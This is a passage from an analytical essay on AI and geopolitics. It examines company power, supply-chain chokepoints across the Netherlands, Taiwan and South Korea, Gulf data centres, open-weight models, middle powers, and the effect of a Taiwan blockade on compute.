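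This danger makes the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic harder to judge. Someone planning a coup would want mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. If the government can override a company's limits, it gains more from the country's AI lead but loses a check on its own power. If it can't, a few executives have a veto over national defence. A successful coup would be terrible for the country's citizens but wouldn't necessarily weaken the country abroad. The United States might well lose its democratic allies, while China, which is already authoritarian, has few formal allies to lose.

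### Could the companies become powers themselves?

The political analyst Ian Bremmer, whom Segal quotes, thinks large technology companies already exercise a form of sovereignty over digital space. Segal adds that AI companies could set technical standards before governments do, or cut a weaker state off from models and computing power during a dispute over taxes. With superintelligence, they might be able to seize power outright through cyberattacks, political influence or new weapons.

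AI companies are raising money on a national scale. The $81 billion that Anthropic raised in November is about what Britain spent on its armed forces in 2024, although Britain spends that much every year. The companies have also begun to make something like policy among themselves. In September, Amodei proposed that labs admit permanent outside inspectors, and Altman soon said that OpenAI would do so too, although no government had required it.

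States still have armies, territory and courts, and companies need all three to protect them. A lab's data centres stand on land that some government controls, and governments can imprison its staff. The export order in June cut users off from two of the world's best models, and the government didn't have to send anyone to enforce it in person.

The British state eventually took control of the East India Company, even though the company had around 200,000 soldiers and ruled much of India by the early nineteenth century. Parliament first passed a law to control the company in 1773, but took over its territory and troops only 85 years later, in 1858, after a large rebellion. A government may have far less time to gain control of an AI company. If AI progress speeds up as much as some forecasters expect, a government that took even five years might find that it could no longer run its own army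 or intelligence services without the company's help.

Most governments can't issue an order like the one in June because no leading lab is based in their territory. Brazil or Kenya could ban Claude or fine Anthropic, but neither could force Anthropic to keep serving local hospitals or stop Washington from ordering the company to leave.

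## What if chips, data centres and models are spread across several countries?

If chips, data centres and models are spread across several countries, no country holds the whole AI lead, and each one's power depends on which part it controls. The United States controls most of the important parts today, but it relies on the Netherlands, Taiwan and South Korea for hardware that it can't yet make in large numbers. Spreading AI more widely would usually weaken the link between leading in AI and being the leading power. Taiwan is an exception, because a crisis there could damage the United States' position both in AI and as a great power.

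### The countries behind one model

Suppose OpenAI trains its next model at Stargate Abilene, a data centre in Texas. About 100,000 Nvidia GB200 chips were running there in December 2025, according to *The Compute Coalition*, a study for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026). Nvidia designed the chips in California, but TSMC, the world's largest contract chipmaker, made them in Taiwan. TSMC used machines from ASML in the Netherlands, which gets its optics from the German company Zeiss. The fast memory beside each processor probably came from South Korea, whose companies SK Hynix and Samsung supply about four-fifths of the world market. Workers in Taiwan then joined the processors and memory, a step called packaging.

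Oracle runs the Abilene site and rents its computing power to OpenAI, which is based in San Francisco and hires researchers from many countries. People in most of the world can use the finished model over the internet, but only while OpenAI lets them, because the company does not release the trained parameters. Most people would reasonably call this an American model, but nobody could have trained it without Dutch, German, Taiwanese and South Korean firms.

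Each location gives a government different powers. The table gives rough judgements of what these are and how soon other countries would feel them.

| Part of the chain | Main location | What the government there could do | How soon it would hurt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chipmaking machines | Netherlands | Refuse new machines, spare parts and repairs | Months to years |
| Chip production and packaging | Taiwan | Stop exports of new chips | Weeks to months |
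| Fast memory | South Korea | Stop exports of new memory | Weeks to months |
| Chip design | United States | Ban sales to chosen countries | Months, since old chips keep working |
| Data centre site | Mostly United States | Tax, inspect, switch off or seize it, and perhaps copy the models inside | At once |
| Data centre operator | Mostly United States | Order the company to drop a customer, even abroad | At once |
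| Model owner | United States and China | Order the company to withdraw a closed model | At once |
| Researchers | United States and China | Restrict visas or departures | Years |

The owner of a data centre can matter more than its location, because governments claim authority over their own companies abroad as well as over whatever happens on their territory. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2026) examined 775 existing and planned data centre projects outside the United States. American companies operated 18 per cent of the projects, but these made up 48 per cent of the total value. For projects meant for AI, the American share of the value was 56 per cent.

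Epoch AI's figures imply that about 18 per cent of AI compute is outside the United States and China. If American companies run 56 per cent of that, Washington can claim authority over about 82 per cent of the world's AI compute, compared with the 72 per cent on American soil. This estimate is rough because the data on projects end in 2024 and Richardson and colleagues couldn't identify the operators of a quarter of the AI projects by value.

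The political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman argue that whoever controls the hub of a network can watch what passes through it and cut others off. TRENDS Group's *The Compute Hierarchy* applies this argument to AI compute. The United States used such a position in finance in 2012, when it got Iranian banks disconnected from SWIFT, the messaging system banks use for international payments. Many people credit the disconnection with bringing Iran to nuclear talks, according to Egan's CNAS study *Global Compute and National Security* (2025).

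A country that hosts a data centre has some power, since it can tax the operator, demand a local partner or send in inspectors. Phillips-Robins and colleagues think large hosts might gain something like OPEC's power over oil, because losing a few per cent of the world's compute would hurt. The comparison seems to overstate the hosts' power. Oil can stay in the ground indefinitely, but AI chips need replacing every three to six years, and the host would have to buy the new ones from the countries it was threatening.

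### An alliance holds the lead jointly

The United States already shares its lead in hardware with its allies. In 2019 the first Trump administration persuaded the Dutch government to stop ASML from selling its most advanced machines to China. Egan points out that American export controls still depend on allies' cooperation.

Phillips-Robins and colleagues want the United States to build a loose coalition of democracies on these ties. The United States generates less than half as much electricity as China, but together with its main allies and India it generates considerably more than China does. The White House's security strategy puts the output of allies and partners at $35 trillion and US output at $30 trillion, which together make up more than half of the world economy. The coalition's biggest gap is in critical minerals, because China dominates their processing and could restrict supplies.

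American pressure can drive allies away. In January 2025 the Biden administration sorted the world into three tiers for access to AI chips. It put Poland, Israel and India in the middle tier, limiting how many chips they could import, and Poland's deputy prime minister called the decision "incomprehensible". The Trump administration withdrew the rule that May, but these governments had already seen that Washington was willing to ration their chips. The Dutch parliament has since backed a national cloud under Dutch control.

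But no ally could easily use its position against the United States. ASML's most advanced machines use light sources made in San Diego, so if the Dutch stopped selling the machines, Washington could stop them from building more.

AI leadership and great-power leadership are more closely tied when several countries hold the AI lead jointly. The United States can keep that lead only if the other countries continue to follow it, and having followers is also part of being the leading power. A president who drove away the Dutch, the Japanese and the South Koreans would weaken both kinds of leadership.

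### Data centres move to the Gulf

In May 2025 the United States and the United Arab Emirates (UAE) announced plans for a five-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi. The UAE could reportedly import 500,000 of Nvidia's best chips a year until at least 2027. According to Egan, a fifth of them would go to G42, the Emirati national AI company, and the rest to American companies building data centres there. Abilene needs about two kilowatts per chip, so the Abu Dhabi campus could hold about 2.5 million, or five years of imports at that rate.

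Egan worried that the UAE might eventually overtake the United States in compute and no longer need it as a partner. The study therefore recommends training the most advanced models only in the United States and its closest allies, while American companies sell less powerful computing elsewhere. That danger still looks distant, because G42's share would be 100,000 chips a year, about as many as Abilene alone was running in December 2025, and the American share of new AI compute has risen since the deal.

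Phillips-Robins and colleagues modelled the finances of a 100-megawatt data centre in ten countries to test the common assumption that cheap energy is the Gulf's main attraction. In the United States, such a data centre would be worth about $10 billion over its life. The table shows how much of that value various setbacks would destroy.

| Setback for an American data centre | Loss of value |
|---|---|
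| Opening a year late | $550 million |
| Electricity at twice the price | $441 million |
| No state tax incentives | $338 million |
| 20 per cent tariff on servers from Taiwan, with 60 per cent of it passed on to buyers | $172 million |

Speed matters most because a data centre of this size can earn nearly $200 million a month when its chips are new. Electricity costs less than 5 per cent of revenue in the model's main scenario. The UAE comes first, 3.5 per cent ahead of the United States, largely because a typical project there takes 22 months from approval to first operation, compared with 24 in the United States, 40 in South Korea and 42 in Germany. If American projects took a year longer, the United States would drop from second place to fifth, behind the UAE, Finland, Canada and India. If they took nine months less, the United States would come first.

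These rankings leave out war. In March 2026 Iran struck two Amazon data centres in the UAE and damaged another in Bahrain. If war delayed Emirati projects by six months, raised building costs by 10 per cent and made insurance more expensive, the UAE would fall 1.7 per cent behind the United States. A longer war, with a one-year delay and larger cost increases, would put it 7.8 per cent behind and in sixth place. The model also assumes that data centres earn the same revenue everywhere, so it may rank countries too highly if customers don't trust them with their data.

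The Gulf couldn't host most of the world's AI. AI data centres may need more than 100 gigawatts worldwide by 2030. Running constantly at 100 gigawatts, they would use about 876 terawatt-hours a year, while the Gulf states together generated just over 800 in 2023.

If a large part of American AI moved to the Gulf, the UAE would gain tax revenue and bargaining power but would hardly become a great power. The United States would still control the chips, the models and most of the operating companies. It would also have more to defend, much as it did when it depended on Gulf oil, and Iran could damage American AI without attacking the United States. China might gain some influence too. Egan reports that G42 gave up its Chinese investments to satisfy Washington, but that they went to another fund under the same Emirati sheikh.

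### Open-weight models give most countries near-frontier AI

An open-weight model is the hardest kind of AI to take away from a country. Once a Brazilian ministry has downloaded Moonshot's latest Kimi model, neither the company nor the Chinese government can switch it off. But the ministry's model would be roughly three to seven months behind the best public models, depending on the measure.

In *The Great AI Game*, an analysis for the Austrian Institute for International Affairs, Späth (2026) compares the gap between closed and open models to a rubber band that stretches when a company releases a better closed model and shrinks when an open one catches up. Späth calls this "the great equalizer, for now" because it will last only if the leading companies fail to stop others from replicating their models.

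Training also gets cheaper for followers. Egan cites an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given capability level halves every eight months. At that rate, matching a model that costs $1 billion to train today would cost about $125 million in two years. The leader would have a better model by then, but a follower might not need it.

A country that downloads an open-weight model still needs chips to run it, and a country with a hundred times as many chips as another can run about a hundred times as many copies. ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty* reports that Oxford researchers found cloud data centres with AI chips in only 33 countries, of which only 24 had the infrastructure to train models. *Compute North vs. Compute South*, by Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins, examines how this distribution leaves some countries more able than others to govern AI through the computers on their territory.

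If most countries had models nearly as good as the leader's, leading in models would bring less power. Power would depend more on who had the chips to run them and the firms to use them well, much as Ding's theory of diffusion predicts. The exception is an intelligence explosion, because even a three-month-old model might then be badly out of date.

China gains less control by giving models away than it would by running other countries' data centres, because it can't threaten to withdraw models it has already given away. It has used dependence on it to punish a country before. After the Nobel committee in Oslo gave the 2010 Peace Prize to a Chinese dissident, China restricted imports of Norwegian salmon, and Norway's share of China's salmon imports fell from about 90 per cent to less than 30 per cent by 2013. Free models may still win China goodwill and cloud customers.

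### Are Europe and other middle powers in a different contest?

Späth argues that there are two AI contests. The United States and China are competing to be first, while every other country needs AI that is good enough, on acceptable terms. None of these other countries can control every part of the chain, so they must choose among forms of "managed dependency". CSET's *Securing the future of trusted semiconductor supply chains* also describes full independence as infeasible for most countries and warns that foreign suppliers can restrict or revoke access. Foreign users of Anthropic's best models had their access restricted or revoked in June 2026.

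Europe is far behind in AI despite its wealth. Google owns about a quarter of the world's AI compute, at least five times as much as the European Union hosts. OpenAI's site in Abilene received its first chips in June 2025. That same month, the European Commission received 76 non-binding "expressions of interest" in its planned AI gigafactories, but a year later nobody had started building one. Negele and colleagues put European models six to 12 months behind the frontier. They fear that Europe will have to choose between depending deeply on foreign AI and becoming economically and strategically marginal.

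ASML looks like Europe's best source of leverage, but it's hard to use. If the Dutch blocked ASML's sales to TSMC, American AI companies would feel the effects only gradually, while the United States could cut off European cloud customers the same day. Europe also relies on American troops and weapons for its defence.

Middle powers could share a reserve of computing power as a modest remedy. Portulans Institute's *Programmable Sovereignty* argues that pooled compute would make their dependence reversible without requiring them to build everything themselves. Such a reserve could let hospitals and tax offices keep running open-weight models during a dispute, but it wouldn't be enough to train a frontier model.

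Some middle powers may have more room to bargain. In *Brokerage in the Black Box*, Tran (2026) calls South Korea, Singapore and India "technological swing states". They can put off choosing a side, or work with each great power on different things. They can also act as brokers, because the United States and China can't easily check each other's AI and might both accept tests by a country they trust. This could give Singapore influence over the rules for AI, though not over who has the best models. South Korea could affect both, since American chip designers need its memory chips.

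Späth's distinction is useful for a government deciding whether to spend billions on its own frontier model. It is less convincing as a description of the Netherlands, South Korea or Taiwan, whose decisions directly affect the contest between the two largest powers. It also depends on good-enough AI staying good enough. A country that had to defend itself against a much more capable system would have been part of the main contest from the start.

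### A small state gets ahead

The comments under Davidson's Forethought essay include a dispute over whether a small country could outgrow all the others. One commenter, who worked on *AI 2027*, argued that even Israel might do so if it were six months ahead in an intelligence explosion and nobody attacked or blockaded it. Israel could sell software, drugs and films made by superintelligent AI, use the money to buy minerals, and convert its factories to build robots. If progress were 100 times as fast as normal, six months would equal 50 years of military development at the normal pace.

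The commenter noted that if Israel had 5 per cent of the world's compute and the United States had more than ten times as much, the United States would probably catch up quickly. The example therefore works only if the Americans still need six months, which the commenter admitted was unlikely.

Israel, which produces about 0.5 per cent of world output, would also need extremely fast growth. Even if every other economy stood still, its own would have to double between seven and eight times to match their combined output. To do this in six months, it would have to double every 24 days. The United States, starting from a quarter of world output, would have to double only about every four months. Davidson doubted that anyone could know whether machines and factories would double even every three months so soon after an intelligence explosion.

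Davidson also objected that the leader would need help from companies such as ASML and TSMC, which could demand a large share of the profits or wait six months and deal with the country in second place. The commenter replied that an AI company with superintelligence could buy ASML, hack it, or pay its suppliers and staff to switch sides. Davidson added that an Israeli AI company would do most of its business abroad, so unless it merged with the state, the company might outgrow the rest of the world without Israel doing so.

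The condition that nobody attacks or blockades the leader seems the least realistic. Israel has to import its AI chips, and the American rule of January 2025 would have capped how many it could buy. If Israel led in AI, larger states would have strong reasons to cut it off, buy the leading company or try to steal its model. Israel is widely believed to have nuclear weapons, which might deter an invasion but wouldn't secure its supply of chips. A small state could therefore lead in AI for a few months without being a great power, but a larger country would probably take the lead before the small state became one.

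### Taiwan

Taiwan makes more than 90 per cent of the world's most advanced chips, and Nvidia's Vera Rubin system alone relies on 150 Taiwanese suppliers. China also claims Taiwan as its own territory, so the island is central to both the AI contest and the great-power contest. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S.-China AI Race is Changing the Stakes for Taiwan* argues that AI has raised Taiwan's importance mainly for the United States, because Beijing wanted the island long before large language models existed.

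China could cut Taiwan off without invading. Fox News' *Hormuz chaos sparks warning* (2026) describes an argument by Eyck Freymann of the Hoover Institution that military drills and ship inspections might be enough to scare away insurers and shipping companies. Most chips leave Taiwan by air, so China might have to restrict flights as well. But chip factories need steady power, and Taiwan imports most of its energy. Mint's *The Iran war puts a spotlight on Taiwan risk* reports that Taiwan has at least three months of oil in storage, but about 35 per cent of its energy comes from liquefied natural gas, which is much harder to stockpile. Governments released 400 million barrels of oil from their reserves when the Iran war closed the Strait of Hormuz, but they have no such reserve of chips.

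A blockade of Taiwan would stop the growth of American compute, but existing data centres would keep running. Suppose the world has 100 units of AI compute, with 72 in the United States and 10 in China. Nobody gets new chips from Taiwan, and the United States can't replace them. Chinese factories add three units in the first year, which is roughly in line with Huawei's small output today, and then double their production every year.

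| Years after the cut-off | United States | China | American lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 72 | 10 | 7.2 times |
| 1 | 72 | 13 | 5.5 times |
| 2 | 72 | 19 | 3.8 times |
| 3 | 72 | 31 | 2.3 times |
| 4 | 72 | 55 | 1.3 times |
| 5 | 72 | 103 | China leads |

On these assumptions, a blockade of a few months would hardly affect the ranking, but a five-year blockade would reverse it. The calculation underestimates the United States, which would surely build more chip factories in that time. It also overestimates China, which would lose smuggled chips and might lose imported memory, spare parts for its chipmaking machines, and access to the chips its companies rent abroad.

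A war would be worse for both. It could destroy the Taiwanese factories, and fighting might spread to Japan or South Korea. Cyberattacks or missiles could also disable existing data centres, so neither side could count on keeping the compute it started with. China would probably gain little even if it captured the factories intact. Bloomberg reported in 2024 that ASML could shut down its machines in Taiwan remotely, and the factories would still need foreign parts and chemicals.

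Many Taiwanese hope that their chips act as a "silicon shield", deterring China from an attack that would wreck its own economy. *The Chain of Peace* (Pham and Scholten, 2026) raises the possibility that ASML's machines could also help deter a war. But American export controls have probably weakened the shield. China can't legally buy the best AI chips made in Taiwan, so it has less to lose if production stops. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, Chinese regulators are even considering a ban on using foreign factories for advanced chips. China would still suffer badly from losing trade and the many ordinary chips it buys from Taiwan.

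The United States has more to lose in AI. According to a 2022 industry estimate, losing Taiwanese chips would cut American output by 11 per cent, which would be about $3.4 trillion at the economy's current size (Jacobs, *Washington tells Silicon Valley the Taiwan chip risk is no longer theoretical*). Goldstein (2026) warns that dependence on these chips could become a trap (*Don't let Taiwan's silicon shield become a US silicon trap*).

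Moving production to America would reduce the danger, but only slowly. President Trump has said he expects the United States to have half of the chipmaking business by 2029. Jacobs reports a much lower expectation, about 10 per cent of world output by 2030. In April 2026, chips made in America still had to go to Taiwan for packaging, according to The Straits Times' *The chips chokehold that could end the AI investment boom*.

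Chip factories in the United States would also give Washington less reason to defend Taiwan, and Japan and South Korea might then wonder whether Washington would defend them. If China took Taiwan without a fight, the United States could lose much of its standing in Asia within weeks, even if its data centres still ran the world's best models.
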